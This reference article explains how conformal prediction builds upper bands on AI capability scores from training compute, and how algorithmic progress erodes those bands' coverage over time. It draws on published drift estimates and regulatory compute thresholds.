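# Keeping AI capability prediction bands valid as algorithmic progress shifts what a given amount of compute buys

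## What a capability band promises and how conformal prediction builds one

A capability prediction band predicts a range, or only an upper limit, for an AI model's capability score, given its training compute. The score comes from one benchmark or from an index that combines many. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. Developers and regulators usually know a model's compute before they know anything about its score. They can fit a band to past models whose compute and scores are known, then use the new model's compute to find the range or limit for its score.

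Better methods and data let developers reach the same score with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The expected score at a fixed amount of compute therefore rises over time. Because of this drift, a band that fitted the models of two years ago will probably be too low today.

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn the past errors of any forecast into a band with a known success rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). It needs only one assumption about the forecast or the data, and drift violates that assumption.

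### Who needs an upper limit

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider may still demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to the legal site Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will. PPC Land, in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, notes that this duty applies even in the planning phase. At that point the provider has a compute budget but no model to test, so any argument about capabilities has to rely on a forecast.

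Legal compute thresholds already imply such a forecast. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Such a threshold makes sense as a safety measure only if models below it stay under some level of capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says one strength of compute is that it can be estimated before a model exists, and one weakness is that thresholds may need very frequent updates as algorithms improve. If compute is used at all, the report recommends it as an easy first filter.

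Recent evidence supports this worry. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone can miss capable models.

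### Three different targets

"An upper limit on capability at 10²⁵ FLOP" can mean at least three things, and they call for different numbers.

It can refer to the next model. For example, a developer with one model in training wants an upper limit on its score. The target is a single unknown number, so the limit will either hold or fail.

A capability band can refer to the capability boundary, a high quantile of the scores among models with the same training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use the 98th percentile, so about 2 models in 100 at a given compute should score above it. At 10²⁴ FLOP they put the boundary at 0.83 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and at 0.54 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They avoid the highest observed score because outliers turn up in every model family.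 They want to know what score a developer can attain with a fixed budget and contemporary methods, which is a question about a whole population of models. If someone knew the boundary exactly, it would also be a 98% upper limit for the next model drawn from that population, but researchers have to estimate it from a finite sample, and the estimate can be off.

Or it can refer to the best model that anyone will release, which is what a regulator worried about the worst case has in mind. This target is higher than the other two and depends on how many models people train. If the boundary is known to be exactly at the 98th percentile and 50 new models arrive independently, the chance that all 50 stay below it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% (a calculation made for this reference). So the best of them will more likely than not exceed a limit that is correct for each model individually, even without drift.

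Conformal prediction, in its basic form, deals with the next model. Much confusion comes from reading its output as one of the other two.

A smaller problem is that compute figures differ in what they count. Zhang and colleagues count only the pre-training of the base model, not the tuning that follows. Anthropic's figure includes that tuning, as the forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If a band is fitted to pre-training compute but read at a total compute figure, it gives the limit for a model with more pre-training compute than the one in question.

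### Coverage, and what it averages over

Coverage is the share of new models whose scores fall inside the band. The user picks a target, written 1 − α, in advance; α = 0.1 means 90%. Write C for a model's training compute, Y for its score and U(C) for the upper limit at that compute. The guarantee then reads

P( Y ≤ U(C) ) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability runs over everything random in the problem: which past models happened to set the band, how much compute the new model uses, and how it scores. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

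A band can meet its coverage target on average and still fall well short for some models. Suppose a 90% limit holds for 98% of the models below 10²⁵ FLOP and 82% of those above, with equal numbers on each side. The band meets its target, yet nearly one in five of the large models exceeds the limit, and those are the models the law is meant to address. Averaging over time can hide the same problem. A limit that holds for every model in its first year, 95% in the second and 75% in the third has 90% coverage over the three years if each year has the same number of releases, but a quarter of the models released in the third year exceed it.

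Ideally, a band would have 90% coverage at every compute level separately, but no method can deliver that in a useful form without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if compute varies continuously, any procedure with this property for all possible data must, at each compute level, include any given score with probability at least 1 − α. This applies even to scores that no model has come near, so the band is uninformative. The problem arises because any finite set of past models leaves gaps along the compute axis, and scores could spike inside a gap without the data revealing it. Smoothness assumptions rule out such spikes, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

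A compromise is to divide the compute axis into a few bins, fixed beforehand, and calibrate a separate margin in each. Coverage then holds within each bin, but every bin needs enough past models of its own, and these are scarce at the top of the compute range.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most commonly used version is split conformal prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) give the algorithm for two-sided bands in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. For an upper limit alone, the algorithm is as follows.

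1. Divide the past models into two groups. Fit the base forecast to one of them. This is a curve f(C) that gives the central prediction at compute C. The other group, of n models, is the calibration set.
2. For each calibration model, compute the residual R = Y − f(C), the actual score minus the forecast. A positive residual means that the model beat the forecast.
3. Sort the residuals from lowest to highest and take the one ranked k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This residual is the margin q. If k is larger than n, there is no such residual, and q is infinite.
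4. The upper limit at any compute is U(C) = f(C) + q.

The forecast can be a scaling law, a straight line or a guess. A bad forecast produces large residuals and therefore a high limit, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

Separating the two groups matters because fitting pulls a curve towards the points it is fitted to, which makes its errors smaller on those points than on new ones. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from these in-sample errors can "grossly undercover".

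For a two-sided band, one ranks the absolute values of the residuals instead and applies the resulting margin both above and below the prediction. One can also use the signed residuals to compute separate upper and lower margins, with α/2 for each side.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The capability score is an index from 0 to 100. The base forecast is 60 at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Nine calibration models, in order of release, have these residuals:

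−2, +3, −7, +1, +6, −5, 0, +4, −3

The sorted residuals are −7, −5, −3, −2, 0, +1, +3, +4, +6. For a 90% target, k = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, and the ninth residual is +6. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a forecast of 70, so its upper limit is 76. With an 80% target, k is 8, the margin is +4 and the limit falls to 74. With a 95% target, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10. There is no tenth residual, so the margin is infinite and the limit is the maximum possible score, 100.

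### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the past and new models doesn't change their joint probability. If the ten models in the example were shuffled and their release dates hidden, no statistical test could identify which one came last. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't required. For example, the models are still exchangeable if the benchmark is harder than expected and all ten scores drop by the same unknown amount.

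Treat the forecast as fixed, since other models determined it, and suppose that no two residuals are equal. Call the new model's residual R*.

1. The new score is within the limit exactly when R* ≤ q. That is the same as R* having rank k or lower among all n + 1 residuals, the n old ones and itself.
2. By exchangeability, R* is equally likely to have any of the ranks 1, 2, …, n + 1. Each has probability 1/(n + 1).
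3. The probability of rank k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), so the band is not needlessly wide. In the example, each of the ten models is equally likely to have the largest residual. The limit fails only if the new model has it, and the probability of that is exactly 1 in 10.

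The n + 1 in the conformal rank follows from the same argument. With ten calibration models, the naive choice for a 90% limit is the ninth-smallest residual. But the new model brings the total to eleven, so the actual coverage is 9/11, or 82%. The conformal rank is ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%.

A limit is less likely to hold for all of several future models than for the next one alone. If the limit is set at the highest of n calibration residuals, the probability that m further models all stay within it is n/(n + m), the chance that the highest of all n + m residuals belongs to the calibration set. In the nine-model example, the limit has a 90% chance of holding for any one new release but only a 9/19, or 47%, chance of holding for all of the next ten (a calculation made for this reference).

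### How many past models it takes

The margin is finite only if k ≤ n. That means (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) calls a pair of n and α that meets this condition "feasible". Below the minimum n, the guarantee still holds, but only because the limit is infinite and covers everything. Separate upper and lower margins at α/2 each need n ≥ 2/α − 1, so such a 90% band needs at least 19 models.

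With the minimum number of calibration models, the margin is the highest residual, so one model determines how far the band extends above the forecast. If the best performer in the example had beaten its forecast by 15 points instead of 6, the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 85, not 76.

Another reason to use more than the minimum number of calibration models is that the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and a user has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution without ties, the coverage from a given set of n calibration models follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), when (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. With nine models and a 90% target, this is Beta(9, 1), for which the chance of coverage falling below a level x is x⁹. The computed limit therefore has a 13% chance (0.8⁹)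 of covering fewer than 80% of future models. With 99 calibration models, the standard deviation of coverage falls from 9 percentage points to 3.

A cautious user can ask for 95% confidence that the band built from their particular calibration set reaches the target coverage. If the limit is the highest of n residuals, this requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The right-hand column below was calculated from that formula for this reference.

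| Target coverage | Fewest calibration models for a finite limit | Fewest for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 98% | 49 | 149 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

These counts exclude the models used to fit the forecast. They are easy to reach with ordinary open-weight models, of which Zhang and colleagues use thousands, but hard to reach with models near the frontier whose compute is known, especially because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret.

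Full conformal prediction avoids the split by using all past models for both fitting and calibration. It requires more computation because it refits the forecast for every candidate value of the new score, with that candidate included in the data. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that full conformal procedures also cannot, in general, guarantee coverage for the calibration set in hand, whereas split procedures can.

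### The step that drift breaks

Suppose later models are systematically better at equal compute. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof still hold, because step 1 only restates what it means to be under the limit and step 3 is arithmetic. Step 2 fails because the new model's residual is no longer equally likely to take any rank. The forecast comes from older models, and the new one tends to score above it. High ranks each become more probable than 1/(n + 1), and the top rank, which breaks the limit in the nine-model example, gains the most probability.

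The loss of coverage depends on the size of the drift relative to the ordinary scatter of residuals. In a simple example, the calibration residuals are independent and spread evenly over 16 points, from −8 to +8, roughly like the nine invented ones. The new model's residual comes from the same range shifted upwards by a fraction d of its width. With nine calibration models and a 90% target, the upper limit's coverage is 0.9 − d + d¹⁰/10 (a calculation made for this reference). A shift of 4 points, a quarter of the range, reduces coverage to 65%, and a shift of 8 points reduces it to 40%. The same shift would raise a lower limit's coverage above its target, so a two-sided band's overall coverage can fall by less than its upper limit's coverage.

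Step 2 can also fail for reasons other than steady progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so the next large model often uses more compute than any calibration model. If the forecast curve has the wrong shape in that range, the new residual differs from the old ones even with no algorithmic progress. Model families can also break step 2. Nine fine-tuned versions of one base model resemble each other, and a tenth model from a different laboratory is not interchangeable with them.

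*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverage gap as the target coverage minus the actual coverage, and bounds it by how much the joint distribution of the residuals changes when the new model swaps places with a past one. If the swap makes no difference for any past model, the gap is zero. Under gradual drift, the swap should matter less for more recent models.

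Collecting more models from the old period does not restore the lost coverage. In the example with the 4-point shift, with thousands of calibration models we could estimate the 90th percentile of the old residuals almost exactly, but coverage of the new model would still be 65%.

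## How fast the link between compute and capability moves

How quickly a fixed band loses coverage depends on how fast the link between compute and capability shifts. The most useful published estimate of that speed comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

### One equation for compute and algorithms

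A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long-run progress, because models often go from very low scores to near 100% within a year or two. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assume that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A least-squares fit then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. The unit is arbitrary. They fix it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 is about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5.

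Neither training compute nor release date enters that fit. Compute comes in afterwards, through a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

C now stands for the capability score, not compute. F is training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168, so ten times the compute raises the score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, whatever the starting point.

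When b rises, developers can reach the same C with less compute. Setting k ln F₁ + b₁ equal to k ln F₂ + b₂ and solving for the ratio gives

F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k).

### Separating better algorithms from bigger training runs

Developers increased compute and improved their methods over the same years, so a line fitted through all models is too steep because its slope includes gains that came from better methods. Ho and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating the slope, k, only within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the average of the unrounded values is 0.168.

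Once k is fixed, each model's b is C − k ln F. Ho and colleagues find that b rises by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, meaning those that set a new capability record on release. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers need about 6 times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

This estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because F doesn't include the larger model's compute. Including them makes a fourth family (Qwen 2.5) usable but changes the estimate little, to a yearly saving of about 5 times.

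The estimate looks plausible next to the overall growth of the frontier, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.55 units a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate of about 5 times a year for compute in the largest training runs. With k at 0.168, that adds 0.27 units a year, and the rise in b brings the total to 0.57 (a calculation made for this reference). The check is weak because b comes from the same capability scores, but it suggests that compute and algorithms have contributed about equally.

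### Why the range runs from 1 to 50 times

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times for the yearly compute saving. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, how much capability rises with compute, which affects the result twice. If k is smaller, more of the observed progress must come from better methods, so b has to rise faster. The formula then divides this larger rise by the smaller k and takes the exponential of the result.

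The table shows their central estimates for different ways of doing the calculation.

| Method | Rise in capability at fixed compute, units a year | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama | 0.30 | 5 times |
| k from Llama 2 | 0.26 | 4 times |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 20 times |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 0.21 | 2.7 times |
| One regression on compute and release date | 0.37 | 20 times |
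| Direct comparison of similar models | 0.4 (median) | 10 times (median) |

Each of these methods has a weakness. Ho and colleagues doubt the low slope for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Using all models reintroduces the bias that the family method was meant to avoid. The single regression cannot easily separate the effect of compute from that of release date because both rose together.

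The direct comparison doesn't require k. Ho and colleagues get their figure at fixed compute by taking models within a factor of √2 of some compute level and following the best of them over time, which closely matches the definition of drift. But each of the 19 compute levels has only three to ten models, and the yearly rise varies from 0.1 to 1.6 units. Comparing individual models can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement per year if taken literally.

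A capability band predicts a score at a given compute, so the middle column is the relevant one. Its central estimates differ by a factor of two, while those in the right-hand column differ by a factor of seven. Allowing for statistical error too, Ho and colleagues estimate that scores at fixed compute rise by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. That range is still wide, but much more manageable than 1 to 50.

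The value of k matters again when the new model is larger than the calibration models. For a model with ten times their compute, the forecast rises by 0.28 units if k is 0.12 and by 0.46 units if k is 0.20. The difference equals about seven months of drift at the central rate (calculated for this reference).

### Rival estimates and what they count

Published estimates of the yearly compute saving range from 3 to 60 times, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). A 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is near the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that developers needed half as much compute after 8.4 months, a saving of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage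 in which a model learns from a large body of text, so it misses gains from later tuning.

The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. These figures are a bad guide to drift because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out, they also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

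Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise a deeper objection. They tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study implies. They removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

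Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with scale. The other large contributor was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that they could reconstruct at 2023 compute levels. But their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations.

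The measured rate of progress may depend on the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay revised in February 2026, argues that the 8-month halving time is largely an artefact. In its example, developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. Efficiency measured against LSTMs would still seem to improve every year, but a band calibrated on Transformers would stay valid because every later model would lie on the same line. A band's validity depends on drift relative to its own calibration models, which a rate measured against 2012 technology can overstate.

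The essay also argues that core learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author, who disclaims expertise, attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, distillation and tuning for particular hardware. One example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at a 600th of the training cost. The essay roughly splits this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data.

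For a band, better data counts as algorithmic progress, as it does in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it raises the score at fixed compute just as a better architecture does. Cheaper chips and optimisations that only make chips run faster don't count, because F measures operations, not cost. That leaves a factor of 5 × 8 = 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year. With k at 0.168, the drift is 0.09 units a year (a calculation made for this reference), slightly below the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and an estimate at its level of capability leaves out most of what developers have since gained from tuning and reasoning.

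### Changes of pace

The simplest form of drift is a steady rise in b, which raises the expected score by the same amount at every compute level. Anyone who knows the rate of that rise can move the band up to match, but the rate seems to change.

Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on frontier models, and it placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it, almost twice as fast.

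These slopes combine the effects of compute growth and better algorithms, because frontier models use more compute each year, so they do not measure b alone. If compute grew 5 times a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute contributed 0.27 units a year both before and after the break. Algorithms contributed the rest, which was 0.08 units a year before the break and 0.42 after (a calculation made for this reference). On these assumptions, drift at fixed compute became about five times as fast, although the pace of the frontier series only doubled. If compute growth also sped up in 2024, the change in b was smaller.

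Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale;
- the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no external tools.

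The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted later releases, mainly those in the following six months. The first three measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines describe the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

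WeirdML shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes models easier to train. A drift rate estimated on one index may be wrong for another.

The timing of the acceleration is also unclear. Ho and colleagues place the break several months before the first reasoning models, while Epoch AI links the acceleration to their arrival. A sudden jump in late 2024 could explain both results, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump may match the data best by bending early.

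A sudden jump disrupts a prediction band more than a gradual change does. Reasoning models use extra compute while answering, and F does not include it, so their whole advantage appears as a higher b. Their residuals rise immediately, while those of other models released in the same month need not change.

The pace may be changing again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They add that this is only one data point.

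### Drift that grows with compute

Better algorithms can also change the slope k. Suppose k rises from 0.168 to 0.188 and the old and new lines cross at 10²³ FLOP. The expected score stays the same at 10²³ FLOP but rises by 0.05 units at 10²⁴ and by 0.14 at 10²⁶ (calculated for this reference). If most calibration models are small, their residuals will hardly change, and the band will seem valid until a large model scores above it.

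Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large scales. But both of the scale-dependent changes they identified had happened by 2022, and the newer Transformer components they tested made almost no difference to the slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k may change, but they had too few frontier models at widely different compute levels to test this. Their own slopes show no sign of rising. The slope for Llama 3.1 is lower than the one for Llama 2, but with four models per family this is very weak evidence.

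### Scores that change after release

A finished model's capability score can also change, for example through better elicitation, where evaluators get more out of it with better prompts, better tools or more computing time per question. If they test new models this way but don't retest the old ones, the new models' residuals are higher even if training methods haven't improved.

The index itself is another reason, because Epoch AI fits it jointly to all the data, so a model's score can shift when other models or benchmarks are added, even if that model has no new results. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By October 23, Fable 5.1 was at 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and in November Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra's score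 as 169.

Early in November, Epoch AI also switched the index to a Bayesian model, which treats each score as a probability distribution. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. However, the new version is sensitive to how it treats perfect benchmark scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

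These revisions are small but not negligible. The index sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and the record rose 24 points from there in the 15 months to Fable 5.2. At that pace, Astra's 3-point revision equals about two months of frontier progress (this report's calculation).

Stable model rankings do little to keep a band valid, because a band depends on the distances between scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale and removed benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. Model rankings before and after the removal had a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between scores changed enough to alter the measured trend in quality-adjusted AI prices by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a trend of only 0.73.

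Unlike real progress, a revision of the index is fairly easy to deal with, because one can recompute the forecast and all the residuals from a single version. It would be a mistake to compare a new model's score on the current version with a margin from an older one.

### The running example

To compare methods on equal terms, the running example uses the simplest form of drift and these fixed numbers:

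- b rises by 0.297 units a year at a constant rate, and k stays the same.
- Residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 units.
- Developers release ten models a year at even intervals, so b rises by about 0.03 units from one model to the next.

The rise in b is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for frontier models. The standard deviation is an assumption, chosen so that six months of drift equals about one standard deviation. The normal distribution is an approximation. Ho and colleagues describe their residuals as roughly normal, and one statistical test is consistent with this, but three others reject normality. The approximation matters most for limits far out in the tail, such as 98% or 99%.

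Suppose someone fits the forecast and sets a 90% upper limit today, with so much data that estimation error is negligible, and then never updates either. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the margin is 1.28 × 0.15, or 0.19 units. After t years, the average new model beats the old forecast by 0.297t. The share of new models that stay within the limit is therefore

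coverage = Φ((0.19 − 0.297t) / 0.15) = Φ(1.28 − 1.98t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The results, calculated for this reference, are as follows.

| Age of the band | Average new residual | Coverage of the 90% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 90% |
| 3 months | 0.07 | 78% |
| 6 months | 0.15 | 61% |
| 9 months | 0.22 | 42% |
| 1 year | 0.30 | 24% |
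| 18 months | 0.45 | 5% |

Of the ten models released in the first year, an average of about four exceed the limit, compared with one if the 90% limit were valid. After a year, a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the score that the old forecast gives for 10²⁶ FLOP.

These numbers are sensitive to the inputs. If b rises by only 0.1 units a year, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, the limit still covers 73% of new models after a year. If b rises by 0.5 units, it covers 2%. The assumed scatter matters about as much. At the central rate of drift, raising the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.30 makes coverage after a year 61%, because the wider margin absorbs more of the rise, while lowering it to 0.10 makes coverage 5%.

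Recalibrating on recent models is a limited remedy because there are few of them. At ten releases a year, the nine calibration models needed for a finite 90% limit take most of a year to appear. The last nine are on average half a year older than the next model, and in that time the expected score at fixed compute rises by one standard deviation.

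## Choosing the forecast that the band is built around

There are too few recent models for recalibration alone to remove drift, but a forecaster can also correct for drift earlier, in the base forecast f(C). Conformal prediction sets only the margin q in the upper limit f(C) + q, and q comes from the forecast's residuals. If the forecast rises as fast as models improve, the residuals stay level and the margin needs no correction.

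Forecast errors harm the band only when they change between the calibration models and the new model, because the margin accounts for a constant bias.

Barber and colleagues proved a coverage bound that has the same implication, because it depends on how much the residuals change, and the raw data can change far more than the residuals. They also simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcome shifted gradually over 2,000 points. A standard conformal band around an ordinary least-squares forecast, with a 90% target, covered 83.8% of new points and had an average width of 3.73. Giving recent points more weight in the margin raised coverage to 88.8% but widened the band to 4.29. When they also gave recent points more weight in the forecast, coverage rose to 90.7% and the width fell to 3.45, making the band narrower than the standard one.

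### Compute, release date or both

A forecast from compute alone is k ln F + b, with b frozen at its value on the day of the fit. In the running example, its residuals rise by 0.297 units a year, so the coverage of a 90% limit falls to 24% within a year. Such forecasts looked promising in 2023, when Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* fitted S-curves to smaller models and predicted the benchmark scores of larger ones. The mean error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute, but this is weak evidence about drift because the larger models were not necessarily newer.

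The natural extension is to add release date:

f = k ln F + b + gt

where t is the number of years since the fit and g is the assumed yearly rise in b. With g at exactly 0.297, the residuals in the running example stop drifting and the limit covers 90% of new models at any age.

In practice, forecasters have to estimate g. If k is known and a forecaster fits the time trend to 20 models released over two years, the standard error of g is 0.06 units a year. This error matters more the further ahead one forecasts. A year after the last of the 20 models, average coverage is about 84%, even though the true rate never changed (calculated for this reference, with the margin still at 0.19).

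Frontier data alone also can't show how much of the yearly gain belongs to k and how much to g, because compute and date rise together. This hardly matters for the next frontier model, since the errors in the two terms cancel, but they don't cancel for a model off the trend. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and k is estimated at 0.20 instead of 0.168, g comes out at 0.245, and the forecast for a model with a tenth of the frontier's compute is 0.07 units too low. Coverage for such models is then 79% (a calculation made for this reference), and they are the ones most likely to fall under a compute threshold. It is safer to estimate k from model families that share a training recipe, as Ho and colleagues do, and to use release dates only to estimate g.

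A forecast from date alone gives every model released on the same day the same expected score. That can work for frontier models, as long as their compute stays on trend. If compute growth stopped, the forecast's overshoot would grow by 0.27 units each year. Differences in compute also add to the residuals. If models scatter around the compute trend with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the 90% margin is 0.31 units instead of 0.19 (both figures calculated for this reference). A limit that ignores compute also can't be used to justify a compute threshold. The great advantage of forecasting from date alone is that release dates, unlike most frontier compute figures, are public.

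### A backtest on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from compute with forecasts from release date, using 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. It predicted benchmark scores from each input in three ways. The first used an S-curve to predict the score directly from the input. The other two first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. One used PC-1, a single number that summarises performance across benchmarks, and the other used an Elo rating based on users' choices between two models' answers.

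They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The errors below are root-mean-square errors for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
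|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best routes both start from release date. But compute did slightly better than date in the direct comparison, so date's lead comes from the intermediate step. Compute also did better in a separate test that included all models, not just those at the frontier, with an error of 0.102 compared with 0.146 for date. A likely explanation is that date reflects both compute and algorithms at the frontier, where the two rise together, but is a poor guide to the size of an ordinary model.

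This is an early-2025 result from a small sample, and some of its test windows lasted only two months. In the running example, two months of drift is a third of a standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish a forecast that handles drift from one that doesn't. None of the six routes combined compute with date. Root-mean-square error is also an imperfect guide for choosing a base forecast, because it penalises a constant bias that the conformal margin would correct anyway.

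Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the shift to reasoning.

### Forecasting models larger than any in the calibration set

Even without drift, a forecast has to extrapolate when the next model is larger than all earlier ones. Uncertainty about the slope of a scaling law then grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated, and a change in optimisation or data can alter the curve, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out.

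In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) address this problem for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They simulated training runs resembling those of Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, and forecast the loss at scales beyond the calibration range. Ordinary 95% regression intervals reached only 61.3% joint coverage. A split conformal version, which measures residuals relative to the predicted loss, produced wider intervals and reached 89.7% against a target of 90%.

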